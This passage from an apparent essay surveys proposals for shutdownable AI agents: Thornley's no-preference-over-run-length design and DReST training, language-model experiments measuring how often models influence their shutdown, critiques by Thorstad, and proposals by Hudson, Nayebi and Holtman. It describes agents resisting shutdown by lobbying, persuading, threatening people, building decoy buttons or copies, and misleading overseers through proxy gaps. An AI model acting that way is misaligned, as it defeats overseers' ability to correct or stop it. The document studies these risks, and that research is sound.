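Most of the conditions can't be dropped without serious drawbacks. An agent that didn't think even one step ahead would be useless, and one that didn't care about better chances of getting what it wanted could hardly act sensibly under uncertainty. We might be able to train an agent with intransitive preferences, but Thornley finds it hard to see how this would stop it from tampering. Utility indifference drops the condition that preferences don't depend on the available options, and it has the failures that Soares and colleagues found.

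The obvious condition to drop is the one that makes the agent indifferent to tampering with the button. Trainers could try to make the agent averse to tampering by putting it in situations where it can block a human's access to the button, and giving it a lower reward whenever it does. Thornley worries that this aversion may not be general or strong enough. A capable agent could also talk people out of pressing the button, threaten them, build a decoy button, or make copies of itself that ignore the button. Trainers can punish each of these when they think of it, but they can't tell whether the agent has learned to avoid all tampering or only the kinds they punished. The aversion might also hold throughout training and then give way when the agent finds an unusually large prize.

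Trainers can also make an agent impatient by rewarding early results more than late ones. Each increase in impatience reduces how much the agent will sacrifice to tamper, but also makes it less useful. In 2024 Thornley found no condition for which the answer to both of his questions was clearly yes, though he said he was still working on completeness.

### An agent with no preference about how long it runs

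An incomplete agent can lack a preference between two things without finding them equally good. Someone who can't decide between a week in the mountains and a week by the sea may still be undecided after the seaside hotel offers a free breakfast. If she had found the two holidays equally good, the breakfast would have made her prefer the seaside. The mathematics of incomplete preferences allows such gaps, and the argument about the 36 pairs fails for agents that have them.

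Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes leaving gaps in an agent's preferences where shutdown is at stake, so that it has preferences only between histories of the same length. The agent prefers three coins to one if it must run for ten minutes, and a hundred coins to ninety if it must run for an hour. But it has no preference between any ten-minute run and any hour-long one, however many coins either contains. Pressing the shutdown button makes a history shorter, and the agent has no preference about whether that happens.

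This covers only pairs of histories with fixed lengths, but real decisions usually involve lotteries over many possible lengths. Thornley therefore adds further conditions and proves from them that the agent must maximise expected utility while treating the probabilities of the different lengths as if nothing it did could change them.

Suppose the delivery robot has an even chance of an early or a late shutdown if it leaves its switch alone, and will deliver 4 parcels before an early shutdown or 10 before a late one. If it first disables the switch, the delay means it delivers one parcel fewer in either case, but the chance of a late shutdown rises to 90 per cent. An ordinary maximiser expects 7 parcels from leaving the switch alone and 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.4 from disabling it, so it disables the switch. The new agent uses an even chance for both options. It scores disabling the switch at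 ½ × 3 + ½ × 9 = 6, which is less than 7, so it leaves the switch alone.

The agent avoids this failure because it won't give up parcels to change when it shuts down. If disabling the switch lost it no parcels, the two options would tie, and if disabling the switch gained it a parcel at every run length, the agent would do so to get the parcel. Any assessment of the proposal should therefore include its assumption that resisting shutdown nearly always requires the agent to give up something it can recover only by running longer.

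### The training reward

To train such an agent, researchers need to define a lack of preference in terms of behaviour. They count an agent as preferring one option to another if it would reliably choose that option, and as lacking a preference if it chooses between them at random. A well-trained agent should therefore pick a run length at random and then do as well as it can within that length.

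The reward meant to produce this has the unwieldy name Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent plays the same small task many times. On its i-th attempt, collecting a coin of value c earns it

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, n is how often the agent has already chosen this run length, k is the number of run lengths available, and m is the value of all the coins it could have collected in a run of this length.

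Suppose λ = 0.8, there are two run lengths, and the agent chose the short run on its first two attempts. On the third, the multiplier is 0.8 for another short run and 1.25 for a long one. An agent that keeps choosing the same length earns less and less for it. Alternating would be best, but every attempt looks the same to the agent, so it can't tell which length is due and can do no better than choose at random.

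Dividing by m matters just as much, because an agent that collects the only coin available in a short run gets the same reward as one that collects all hundred in a long run. The number of coins available in a longer run therefore doesn't affect which length the agent learns to choose.

### The experiments

Thornley et al. first trained simple agents with this reward in gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves from square to square (*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*). Cullen, Garland and colleagues then used it to train neural networks and language models, which they tested on tasks not included in the training (*Towards Shutdownable Agents*, 2026).

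In their gridworlds, the agent collects coins of different values and shuts down after a set number of moves, unless it steps on a button that delays the shutdown. They trained agents with two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, for 100 million moves each. For comparison, they trained other agents with a default reward that depends only on the coins collected.

They used two scores. *Neutrality* measures how evenly the agent divides its choices among run lengths:

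Neutrality = −Σ P(length) × log₂ P(length)

With two lengths it is 1 for an even split and 0 for an agent that always picks the same one. A split of 79 to 21 gives about 0.74. *Usefulness* is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, where "available" means available in a run of the length it has chosen, averaged over its choices:

Usefulness = Σ P(length) × (coins expected at that length ÷ most coins possible at that length)

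The language model was Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. Its input was short descriptions of choices between coins, with and without the delay button. The coin values ran from 1 to 25 in training and from 30 to 55 in the test.

| Agent | Reward | Usefulness in test | Neutrality in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | default | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO | DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C | default | 0.635 | 0.000 |
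| A2C | DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | default | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | DReST | 1.000 | 0.966 |

In a thousand test scenarios, the long run always offered the better coin, by varying amounts. The default language model chose it every time. The DReST model chose the best long run 436 times and the best short run 564 times, and never took a worse option of either length. Its continued randomising suggests a gap in its preferences rather than exact indifference, because an exactly indifferent model would have chosen the long run whenever it offered a better coin.

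In the gridworlds, the agents scored higher on usefulness than the default agents, which surprised Cullen and colleagues. The default agents did better on the boards they had trained on but worse on new ones. The researchers suspect that choosing at random keeps an agent from memorising its training boards. They had also worried that repeating each board 32 times would slow learning. It did not in the gridworlds, but the language model took considerably longer to reach full usefulness than it did with the default reward.

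These results show that the reward produces random choice between run lengths. Cullen and colleagues separately tested whether it produces an agent that leaves its overseers alone, using 100 further prompts. In these, the model could influence a human overseer, which raised its expected reward but lowered what it could collect in a run of any given length. The default model took this option 91 per cent of the time and the DReST model 47 per cent. The DReST model's figure is hard to interpret because an agent of the intended kind would never take the option, while a model that had only learned to choose at random would take it about half the time.

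A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* has a better test, with two larger models and 500 prompts in which influencing the time of shutdown leaves the agent worse off at every run length. After training, the average probability of choosing to influence it fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama started below one half and moved further from it, so coin-tossing can't be the whole explanation. The share of prompts on which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice fell from more than half to almost none. However, the theory describes an agent that never makes this choice, and the trained models still made it with a probability of roughly a quarter.

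In the control prompts, Qwen became nearly indifferent to influencing shutdown when doing so lost it no points, and favoured it when it brought more points at every run length, as the theory predicts. Llama remained reluctant in both cases. Its reluctance may be harmless, but it is not the disposition that Thornley describes. It looks more like an aversion to influencing shutdown, which he doubted anyone could make general enough to rely on.

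### The safety tax

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the experiments leave out the main drawback of agents of this kind. He argues that these agents have a high *safety tax*, meaning that they give up a lot of performance in order to be safe.

Suppose an agent can choose between a short run that offers one coin and a long run that offers three. An ordinary agent takes the long run and gets three coins, while an even randomiser gets ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2 on average. If the long run offers a hundred coins, the ordinary agent gets a hundred and the randomiser averages 50.5. Yet the randomiser's usefulness score is 1, the highest possible, in both cases, because the score, like the training reward, divides by the coins available at the chosen length. In the hundred-coin case, for example, the score is ½ × 1/1 + ½ × 100/100 = 1.

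Thorstad compares the agent to a man who reasons that he will either go to jail for not paying his taxes or he won't, and that he should not pay because he would be richer either way. The man forgets that paying affects whether he goes to jail. The agent likewise does its best for each run length and ignores that it could choose a better one. Thorstad says the agent *should* often prefer a longer run, because it can do more good in that time.

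The arithmetic is right, and the number of coins lost has no upper limit. The proportion lost does have a limit, which depends on how many lengths there are. With two equally likely lengths, a randomiser that does its best at each always gets at least half of what the best length offers. With ten, it may get as little as a tenth. Cullen and colleagues say openly that their measure differs from the ordinary idea of usefulness. They are trying to remove the preference for longer runs, and the later version explains that the ordinary measure would reward agents for reliably choosing them.

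Thornley replies that the agent randomises only when it can fix the length of its run for certain. When the length is uncertain whatever it does, the agent acts like a competent maximiser that is sure it cannot affect the probabilities of the different lengths. Suppose the delivery robot can set off at once and deliver 4 parcels before an early shutdown or 6 before a late one, or charge its battery first and deliver 2 or 12. If early and late shutdown are equally likely, setting off at once delivers 5 parcels on average and charging first delivers 7, so the robot charges first, as an ordinary maximiser would. The agent can therefore plan ahead and accept a loss if shutdown comes early in return for a gain if it comes late.

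That answers the suspicion that such an agent must be feckless, but the loss remains. Suppose a short run is worth 1 coin and a long run 100, and the agent can spend one coin's worth of effort to raise the chance of a long run from 10 per cent to 90. Doing so would bring 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 99 = 89.1 coins on average. The agent won't do it, because it would have one coin fewer at either length, so it averages only 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9. In this case it does much worse than the randomiser did.

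How often such cases arise depends partly on what counts as the end of a run. If a flat battery counts, the robot won't spend a minute plugging itself in to avoid one. If only the operators' button counts, a robot with a flat battery is still in a run, a long and unproductive one, so it has a reason to plug itself in. It then forgoes only the long runs it could get by interfering with the button, and operators who want the hundred coins can leave the button alone. The loss of usefulness looks much smaller in this case, but nobody has measured it. Cullen and colleagues plan to train agents on the full condition and count the coins they collect overall.

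Even if people agreed on the size of the tax, they would still disagree about whether it is worth accepting. Thorstad thinks nobody has adequately defended the assumptions behind the usual arguments that AI systems will resist shutdown with catastrophic results, and he would restate the shutdown problem accordingly. If he is right, accepting the tax protects against something unlikely. Thornley means the proposal as a failsafe for agents whose other goals have gone wrong, and someone who expects that to happen might think the protection well worth half the coins.

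The proposal also depends on how hard the training is. If reliably giving an agent this pattern of preferences is as hard as giving it good goals, the failsafe will fail along with the goals it is meant to back up. Thornley hypothesizes that it is easier, because trainers can see how long a run lasted and the pattern is simple. The later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* leaves this for future tests.

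The other entry is an old failure, the agent that builds machines without a stop feature. In the online discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a reply to a question about subagents concedes that the pattern of preferences doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid this. The agent will build such machines if doing so is worthwhile at every run length. The reply adds that exact copies would share the original's preferences, that capable copies with different preferences are difficult to make, and that the agent wouldn't give anything up to keep its building secret. The last point is reassuring if people are watching. But if leaving out the stop feature saves effort at every run length, the agent has no reason to include it.

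### Two proposals with different prices

Rubi Hudson's corrigibility transformation makes almost the opposite trade-off. It changes a task's rewards so that, as *Towards Shutdownable Agents* summarises it, the agent acts as if it could reject a shutdown request without penalty, and then accepts the request when it comes. The same applies to updates to the agent's goals. For each action, the agent predicts the reward it would get if it could refuse any update without penalty. If an update arrives and the agent accepts it, it receives the predicted amount.

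The delivery robot again receives 10 for a completed delivery and faces an even chance of an update that would end the delivery. Blocking the update channel in advance reduces the robot's payoff by 1. Ordinarily, leaving the channel open is worth 5 and blocking it is worth 9. After the transformation, leaving it open is worth 10, because the robot calculates as if it could refuse the update, and blocking it is still worth 9. The robot therefore leaves the channel open, accepts the update and receives its 10.

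This resembles the compensating payment in utility indifference but seems to avoid the failure with the coin and the arm, because the agent supposes only that it refuses the press, and the coin can still land tails.

The robot in this example loses no deliveries to precaution, so it gives up almost no performance, but the result depends on two assumptions. Hudson assumes that the agent can freely reject updates. If refusing is in fact difficult or impossible, trainers have no experience against which to check the agent's predictions, and if it is easy, they have built a machine that can refuse correction at any time. Hudson also assumes that the agent is *myopic*, meaning that it seeks reward only for its present step. Otherwise, the agent would have a reason to consider how an update would affect its later rewards, and perhaps to steer towards situations in which its own predictions would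 be high. Together, these assumptions give a designer corrigibility with little loss of performance, but a designer who can't guarantee them doesn't know how the agent will behave.

Aran Nayebi (2025) makes a different trade-off in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. He gives the agent several utility functions, which he calls heads, and ranks them. Deferring to people comes first, followed by keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects, and finally the task itself. The weights are so far apart that no gain on a lower head can make up for a loss on a higher one.

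Of the six conditions, Nayebi drops the one about not minding tampering, as trainers would if they punished tampering. This answers Thornley's worry that an aversion might be too weak, because the ranking makes the aversion outweigh any reward from the task. It doesn't answer his worry that the aversion might not be general enough. The agent has to learn each head from data, and what it learns is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for deference or truthfulness. If the proxy for truthfulness misses statements that are accurate but misleading, the agent may mislead people in that way to do its task better, and the ranking won't stop it. Nayebi proves that the chance of a violation stays within a bound that depends on how accurately the agent has learned the heads, but this doesn't make accurate proxies any easier to get. A strict ranking may also keep the agent from doing its task. If the switch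 can always be made slightly more secure, an agent that ranks the switch's security above its task may never start the task, much like the agent that Soares and colleagues imagined endlessly checking that it could still shut down.

### What was bought

Listing the advantages and drawbacks of these proposals makes them easier to compare, but people can disagree about which is which. Thorstad counts an agent's unwillingness to prolong its own run as a loss, while Thornley considers it the whole purpose of the proposal. They can agree on all the payoffs and still disagree about this, because they start from different ideas of what a competent agent would do.

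An escape also isn't worth having just because it gives up little. Physicists could have the direct product of two symmetry groups without dropping any assumption, but nobody wanted it. To judge whether an escape is worth having, we need to know its goal, and the same problem can have more than one goal. Thornley points out that his goal is narrower than corrigibility as Soares and colleagues described it. He asks for an agent that leaves the shutdown button working and under human control. They also wanted the agent to repair the button if it breaks, let people modify the agent itself, and keep doing both as it builds other agents.

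A small case shows the difference. Suppose the delivery robot's off switch has corroded, and cleaning the contacts would take a minute. A working switch makes an early shutdown more likely. An agent that never gives up anything to change the probabilities of different run lengths won't spend that minute, for the same reason it wouldn't have spent a minute breaking the switch. This doesn't matter if the original worry was that machines would fight to stay on, but the robot is still a failure case if the worry was that people would gradually lose the means to correct them.

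## The view that critics of the original proposal should judge the new one

Whether a robot that leaves its corroded switch alone counts as a failure depends on what people were worried about, and an obvious way to find out is to ask them. Someone who has spent years on a problem usually knows more about it than they put into a list of demands, so they may notice that a new model lacks something before they can say what. The person who proposed the model chose its assumptions and has every reason to think it works. If well-informed critics study an escape and keep rejecting it, that is some evidence that the restatement lost part of the original problem.

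Nobody seems to have defended the critics' judgement as a sufficient test. In practice, though, researchers publish results where the critics will see them, and onlookers who cannot follow the proof go by the critics' reaction. How much onlookers should learn from a rejection depends on how often the critic would also reject a genuine escape. Suppose an onlooker thinks an escape is as likely to be genuine as not. If a critic rejects 90 per cent of failed escapes and 30 per cent of genuine ones, a rejection raises the probability of failure from 50 to 75 per cent. If the critic rejects 95 per cent of failed escapes and 90 per cent of genuine ones, a rejection raises it only to about 51 per cent. The onlooker would learn more from this harsher critic's acceptance than from a rejection, since acceptance makes the escape twice as likely to be genuine as not.

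### A safety layer and two sceptical readers

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, claimed to have built a safety layer that makes any utility maximiser corrigible, however advanced, and to have proved it correct. He adopted the five demands of 2015 as his standard and added a sixth. He says his agents meet all six, including the one about subagents and successors, which utility indifference failed to meet.

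In Holtman's running example, an agent runs a car factory that can build ten cars per time step. A petrol car earns the agent 2 points until people press a button to stop petrol production, and −2 afterwards. An electric car always earns 1. Without lobbying, people press the button at the end of the sixth step. The agent can build nine cars instead of ten and use the remaining capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. If one step of lobbying delays the press by one step, the agent gives up 2 points and gains 10, because it builds ten more petrol cars in place of ten electric ones. In his simulations, the agent lobbies whenever it has any power to do so, and with enough power it delays the press for the factory's whole life.

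If an electric car is worth exactly 2 points after the button press, the incentive disappears, but someone would have to set that value in advance. The layer instead uses Armstrong's compensating term, which the agent calculates itself. Holtman proves that the layer works in "a large set of non-hostile universes" and warns that a hostile universe may contain forces strong enough to break it.

Two people objected to the paper in an online discussion in 2021. One, who had helped introduce the concept of corrigibility, had not yet looked at the paper, but he thought the claims in its abstract were very ambitious and said he would be very surprised if it fulfilled them. The other had read about six pages and made two objections, which are easy to confuse.

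He first objected to an assumption that he thought Holtman should have stated. The proof depends on designers being able to pick out the event "somebody has pressed the button" in the agent's model of the world. This is easy in the simulation, where the agent predicts the future by running a copy of the simulator, but the events in a model learned from experience aren't labelled. The critic asked how a very capable agent that receives only a 0 or a 1 from its button would distinguish a person pressing it from a rock falling on it.

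Holtman replied that any press should stop the agent, and that he would rather let a stray rock stop the factory than rely on a machine to recognise humans in an emergency. That deals with the rock, but it would be more dangerous for the agent to miss a real press. If people move the off switch to a new control panel and the agent's model still refers to the old one, the agent may carry on when they press the new switch. For problems of this sort, Holtman had already proposed testing the agent and then keeping its surroundings similar to those in the tests. The critic replied that people might not survive the tests, and asked whether keeping the surroundings the same would mean pausing the world for ever. Holtman answered with the example of a paperclip-making agent that would stay inside its factory, behind barriers, with overseers who were willing to use a kill switch and would keep unfamiliar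 technology out. He accepted that none of this was certain to work. They did not settle the matter, but the argument identified something that Holtman's result depends on and that any account of its drawbacks should include.

The critic's second objection was that Holtman had proved that an agent has a certain formal property and had then called the agent corrigible. In his own work on why agents seek power, the critic writes the formal notion as "POWER" so that readers don't mistake his theorems for claims about power in the ordinary sense. He took corrigibility to be a way of thinking in which an agent knows that its motives may be flawed beyond repair and therefore defers to people. He thought that such an agent would leave its button alone, but that designers couldn't produce one just by making an agent indifferent to the button.

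Holtman agreed that he had proved only the formal properties. He said that mathematicians often use a word in both senses, and that in 2019 he had expected readers to associate "corrigibility" with the 2015 list. He later found that people used it in many different ways. Neither man knew how to begin formalising an agent that doubts its own motives.

This second objection does not affect the proof, but it could still be right that the demands miss part of the original concern. Holtman had already published better evidence for that than his critic offered. The second version of his paper, from 2020, mentions a case from his later work in which an agent provably meets every demand and is still less corrigible than one would like.

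Neither critic claimed to have found a mistake in the proof, and the second said he was mainly judging the abstract. Their scepticism is therefore very weak evidence about whether Holtman met the 2015 demands. A better check would be to work out whether his agent would also leave out the stop feature in the construction project where the earlier agent did, since he claims to meet the demand that this omission violates. A critic's verdict based on that case would have been useful whether or not it favoured Holtman.

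### Ruling out solutions in advance

Commenters had a similar argument under the announcement of the AI Alignment Awards, a research contest. Holtman had said that the technical problem of corrigibility was mostly solved, and he listed papers in support. One commenter replied that some of the listed approaches could not solve the core problem as he saw it. For example, a system that isn't an agent has no reason to resist shutdown, but he thought a machine would have to search for ways to reach a goal in order to do things that people can't. He argued that a language model trained on everything humans know could not solve quantum gravity in one go unless the solution was already implicit in what it had learned. He expected that the other designs on the list might also be corrigible only because they couldn't do anything very impressive.

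Critics help by saying this sort of thing early, since an author would rather learn that a passive system won't count before proving a theorem about one. The exclusion is also reasonable, and Christiano likewise refuses to consider algorithms that nobody would use. But the commenter admitted that he was still working out a definition of the problem, and without one it is hard to say what he had excluded. Holtman recommended one of his own designs, which does search for good plans but judges them by their consequences in a world that its designers specify, and that world may differ from the real one. It is unclear whether such a machine pursues goals in the commenter's sense.

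The commenter also offered to read one paper and explain why it did not solve the problem. He admitted he might be wrong, but a critic who expects to reject a paper before reading it is like the one who rejects 90 per cent of genuine escapes. An onlooker would learn almost nothing from his rejection, but might learn a lot from his reasons.

Another reader in the same discussion, who had read less than half of Holtman's 2019 paper, gave a more useful verdict by judging two questions separately. He thought the paper solved a toy problem, not the problem of making real systems corrigible. But he added that it would be a big deal if Holtman had solved the version with utility functions, which MIRI had failed to solve.

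### Von Neumann's theorem and its readers

Acceptance can also mislead, and the best-known example comes from physics. Quantum mechanics generally predicts only the probabilities of measurement results. *Hidden variables* would be further facts about a particle that fix every result, so that the probabilities only reflect our ignorance of those facts. In 1932 von Neumann proved from four assumptions that there are no states in which every result is fixed. One assumption was that the average of the sum of two quantities equals the sum of their averages, even when nobody can measure the two together.

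Electron spin shows what this assumption does. In suitable units, measuring spin along either of two perpendicular axes gives 1 or −1. Quantum mechanics also has a quantity that corresponds to the sum of these two spin components, and measuring it gives √2 or −√2. Over many electrons, the average of this quantity equals the sum of the two components' averages. But in a hidden state that fixes every result, the average of a quantity is its result, and two numbers that are each 1 or −1 can't add up to √2 or −√2. Requiring hidden states to obey the rule about averages therefore rules them all out.

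Grete Hermann, a German philosopher and physicist, objected in 1935 that von Neumann was not justified in applying the rule to each hidden state. Ordinary quantum states obey the rule, but a hidden-variable theory can reproduce this if the rule holds on average over the hidden states. Physicists took little notice of her objection. Dardashti recounts that Jauch and Piron still called the proof a "rather decisive answer" in 1963. John Bell, who did not know of Hermann's work, made the same criticism in 1966 and later called the proof silly. Mermin (1993), in *Hidden Variables and the Two Theorems of John Bell*, wondered whether those who relied on the proof had ever studied it.

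Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, thinks this story is too simple. Hermann had sent an earlier version of her argument to several leading physicists in 1933. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker replied on Niels Bohr's behalf and immediately conceded that the mathematics alone could not exclude hidden variables. He thought there were strong physical reasons against them, and by June 1934 Werner Heisenberg had persuaded Hermann of this too. Her 1935 essay came out in a little-known philosophical series, and the summary she wrote for a scientific journal did not mention von Neumann. If Dieks is right, physicists who knew the subject well rejected hidden variables for reasons of their own, so their agreement with von Neumann's conclusion was not much of an endorsement of his proof.

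In 1952 David Bohm published a hidden-variable theory that gives the same predictions as quantum mechanics. In his theory a particle in a closed box can be at rest, yet measuring its momentum gives a nonzero result because the measurement sets it moving. Bohm had heard that von Neumann accepted the theory as consistent. Einstein, Wolfgang Pauli and Heisenberg all objected to it, and Dieks points out that they objected to the feature that lets it avoid von Neumann's theorem. Einstein objected even though he believed that quantum mechanics was incomplete and might have been expected to welcome a way of completing it. He and von Neumann need not have disagreed, since a person can dislike a theory and still accept that it is consistent and escapes the theorem.

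Bub (2010), in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, defends von Neumann. When two quantities cannot be measured together, nobody can find their sum by measuring both and adding the results. Bub argues that von Neumann therefore used the rule about averages to *define* the sum, so the rule can't be a false assumption. In the spin example, the sum of the hidden values is 2, 0 or −2, so the measurement that gives √2 must be of something else. On this reading, the theorem excludes theories in which quantum measurements simply reveal values that the particle already had, and Bohm's theory is not one of them.

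Dieks agrees with Bub. Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, reply that another of von Neumann's assumptions already defines the sum, so the rule about averages is a substantive assumption, one he had no reason to impose on hidden states. Acuña (2021), in *von Neumann's Theorem Revisited*, sides with Bub and Dieks. According to *On the Unconditional Validity of J. von Neumann's Proof* (2021), most researchers still regard Bell's criticism as definitive. Bub, Dieks, Mermin and Schack all accept that a theory like Bohm's is possible, so their dispute casts no doubt on his escape. They disagree about which assumption such a theory gives up and whether von Neumann overlooked it.

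### Which verdicts are worth having

Hermann and Bell carry more weight together than either does alone because they reached the same objection independently. Suppose two critics each reject 90 per cent of failed escapes and 30 per cent of genuine ones. Two independent rejections raise the probability of failure from 50 to 90 per cent, but if the second critic merely repeats the first, it rises only to 75. Physicists who cited von Neumann's proof without checking it added little to the case for it, however many there were. The second of Holtman's critics began by saying that he very much agreed with the first, so an onlooker should not count the two as independent judgments.

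Independent critics can still make the same mistake. If Bub is right, Hermann and Bell both misread von Neumann. An onlooker can judge an objection more reliably when it names a case inside the new model, because then it matters less who made it. Anyone can check that 1 and −1 don't add up to √2, and even admirers of Bohm's theory have to accept that the particle in the box is at rest. The complaint that Holtman's agent lacks the right way of thinking gives other people nothing to check. It may be correct, since people often sense that something is wrong before they can say what, but until someone finds a case, others can judge it only by the critic's track record.

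It also helps if critics say beforehand what would satisfy them. Holtman could aim to meet the 2015 list because it was already in print. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* starts from a paraphrase of the 2015 definition. He proves that his agent is exactly corrigible in a single round of an off-switch game, and extends his bound on violations to agents that create other agents. Critics can check whether these theorems meet the written demands without first agreeing on a full definition of corrigibility.

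Authors sometimes complain that critics keep changing the standard. Holtman suspected that his critics wanted a mathematical guarantee of perfect safety in all circumstances. If so, any theorem with conditions would have disappointed them. The second critic replied that he objected to the abstract's broad claim of a safety layer for "arbitrarily advanced" agents. Holtman could fairly have complained if critics had changed their demands merely because he had met them. But Soares and colleagues never presented their list of demands as complete, and a list drawn up before anyone has a solution is likely to omit something.

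Bell's 1966 paper is a good model of how to change a standard fairly. As Mermin and Schack explain, after he rejected von Neumann's rule for hidden states, he required it only for quantities that can be measured together. He proved that this weaker rule still excludes hidden states for any quantum system whose space of states has at least three dimensions, so the result does not cover a single electron's spin. He then challenged his own result, because it depends on the assumption that the outcome of a measurement is unaffected by what else someone measures at the same time. At each stage he explained what was wrong with the old demand and stated the new one, so other people could look for a way round it. Holtman's critics could do the same by checking whether his agent meets the 2015 demands, saying so if it does, and then adding another demand with a case that shows why it is needed. They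 could start with his own example of an agent that meets every demand and is still not corrigible enough.

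## The view that a better question may replace the original

Some people would say that changing the subject can be the right response to an impossibility result, if the old question was badly put or matters less than the new one. Bell, for example, changed the question when he replaced von Neumann's demand on hidden states with a weaker one, and physicists learned more from the new question than from the old one. Philosophers have argued about changing the subject since the 1960s, when Strawson objected to Carnap's method of replacing vague concepts with exact ones.

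### Carnap's method and Strawson's objection

Carnap called his method *explication*. It replaces a vague concept, the explicandum, with a more exact one, the explicatum. Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, lists four requirements that Carnap thought the new concept should satisfy to a sufficient degree:

- *Similarity*: it can do the work of the old concept in most cases where people have used that concept.
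- *Precision*: explicit rules govern its use.
- *Fruitfulness*: it helps people to state many general laws or theorems.
- *Simplicity*: the concept and the laws that use it are simple.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, simplicity decides only between candidates that satisfy the other requirements. Similarity is required to keep the new concept from missing its intended context.

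Carnap's example is replacing "warmer", which depends on how things feel, with "temperature". Things that feel warmer usually have a higher temperature, thermometers give exact rules for applying the new concept, and it appears in simple laws about gases. The two concepts don't always agree, since a metal railing feels colder than a wooden bench at the same temperature, but this difference doesn't matter to a physicist studying gases.

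The formal goal in an impossibility result is an explicatum, a precise concept that replaces an informal one. Soares and colleagues started with a worry about machines that resist correction and replaced it with five demands. Someone who restates the problem is proposing a different explicatum for the same worry, and the first isn't necessarily closer to that worry.

Strawson complained that giving a scientific definition to someone puzzled by an everyday concept is like giving a physiology textbook to a man who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. He wrote that the definition serves only "to change the subject" and doesn't solve the problem. Pinder thinks most readers stop there and miss the better part of the objection, which concerns what it takes to solve a philosophical problem.

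According to Pinder, such a problem typically arises when an argument seems sound but its conclusion seems unacceptable. One example is the argument that some dreams are indistinguishable from waking experience, so I can't tell that I am not dreaming, so I don't know that I am sitting in my armchair. To solve the problem, a philosopher must either find the faulty step and explain why it seemed correct, or show that the conclusion is acceptable and explain why it seemed unacceptable. Defining a new concept of knowledge that blocks the argument does neither, because the argument still seems sound for the old concept.

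Impossibility results pose a similar puzzle because each demand seems reasonable, yet together they conflict. Proving that other demands are compatible doesn't explain that conflict. To meet Strawson's standard, whoever proposes the new demands would have to say which original demand or assumption was mistaken and why it had seemed right.

### Replies to Strawson

In *What Topic Continuity Problem?*, Kocurek denies that replacing a concept has to change the subject. Whether it does depends on what is being replaced and what question people were asking. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union redefined "planet" in a way that excluded Pluto. If the question was what "planet" should mean, the new definition answered it. If astronomers had instead asked what to call the things that fitted the old definition, the new definition would have changed the subject, and "classical planets" would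 have been an answer.

Kocurek makes this precise using a model from the philosopher David Lewis. A question divides all possible worlds into groups, and its answer is the same in every world within a group. A proposal is on topic if it picks out one or more whole groups. This standard is easy to meet. In Kocurek's example, even someone who suggests having dinner inside an active volcano has answered the question of where to eat.

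People can also use the same words to ask two different questions. A child filling in a worksheet who asks "What is a planet?" wants to know a fact, while an astronomer who asks it at a conference may be inviting proposals for a new definition. Similarly, someone who asks "What is corrigibility?" may want to know what people already had in mind, or which property designers should aim for. Holtman's critic seems to have been asking the first question, and Holtman's theorems are a better answer to the second. Belleri suggests that anyone whose terms change meaning during an inquiry may face this difficulty, even if nobody intended the change.

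Others care less about staying on topic. Kocurek cites Viktoria Knoll for the view that the aim is to change to a better topic, and Steffen Koch for the view that topics play no explanatory role in this kind of work. McPherson and Plunkett (2021), in *Topic Continuity in Conceptual Engineering and Beyond*, treat continuity as an advantage that other advantages can outweigh. They think that how much continuity is needed, and what kind, depends on what the people in the conversation care about. Those people may want to avoid misunderstandings, keep drawing the same inferences, or keep thinking about whatever mattered to them when they used the old concept.

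McPherson and Plunkett illustrate this with Peter Railton's proposal to redefine what is good for a person as, roughly, what a nearly omniscient and perfectly rational version of her would want her actual self to want. Suppose people could use the new definition without confusion, but it did not guide their decisions as the old concept did. People who use the word "good" to decide what to do could fairly say that Railton had changed the subject, while those who use it mainly to coordinate with one another could fairly disagree.

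If that is right, two people can judge the same escape differently without either being mistaken, as with the agent that leaves its corroded switch alone. They can settle whether the model changed the subject only by saying which concern they mean.

Using the same word doesn't settle whether the subject has changed, either. In *Fixing Language* (2018), Herman Cappelen defended the revision of concepts against Strawson's objection. Sundell argues in *Changing the Subject* (2020) that the defence works if the objection relies on ordinary judgments about when people are talking about the same thing, but not if it relies on theoretical considerations. For example, it is natural to say that Soares and Holtman both wrote about corrigibility, but this doesn't show that a theorem about Holtman's definition answers Soares's worry.

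*The Old Problem Problem* (2026) raises a stronger objection, that a reply can stay on the subject and still leave the original problem unsolved. The article offers an answer to this objection and also addresses the related complaint that people who revise concepts answer questions nobody asked.

The philosopher of science Thomas Nickles proposed that a problem consists of the constraints on its solution and the demand that someone find a solution. If he is right, dropping any constraint strictly speaking changes the problem, so merely objecting that someone has changed it is uninformative. It is more useful to ask what the dropped constraint was for and whether anyone still needs it.

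### A narrower shutdown problem

Thorstad makes three changes to the shutdown problem as Thornley states it. He replaces the button with a request, which people might make in many ways. He no longer forbids the agent to cause its own shutdown. And he limits the problem to circumstances in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In those circumstances the agent must shut down when asked and not try to prevent the request. It must otherwise be competent.

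He makes the last change because he is interested in a particular argument. Some people argue that AI could destroy humanity, others object that we could simply turn it off, and the first group replies that this would be difficult. For the reply to work, turning the AI off has to be difficult when it is about to cause a catastrophe, so a machine that refuses to stop during a harmless task doesn't help the argument.

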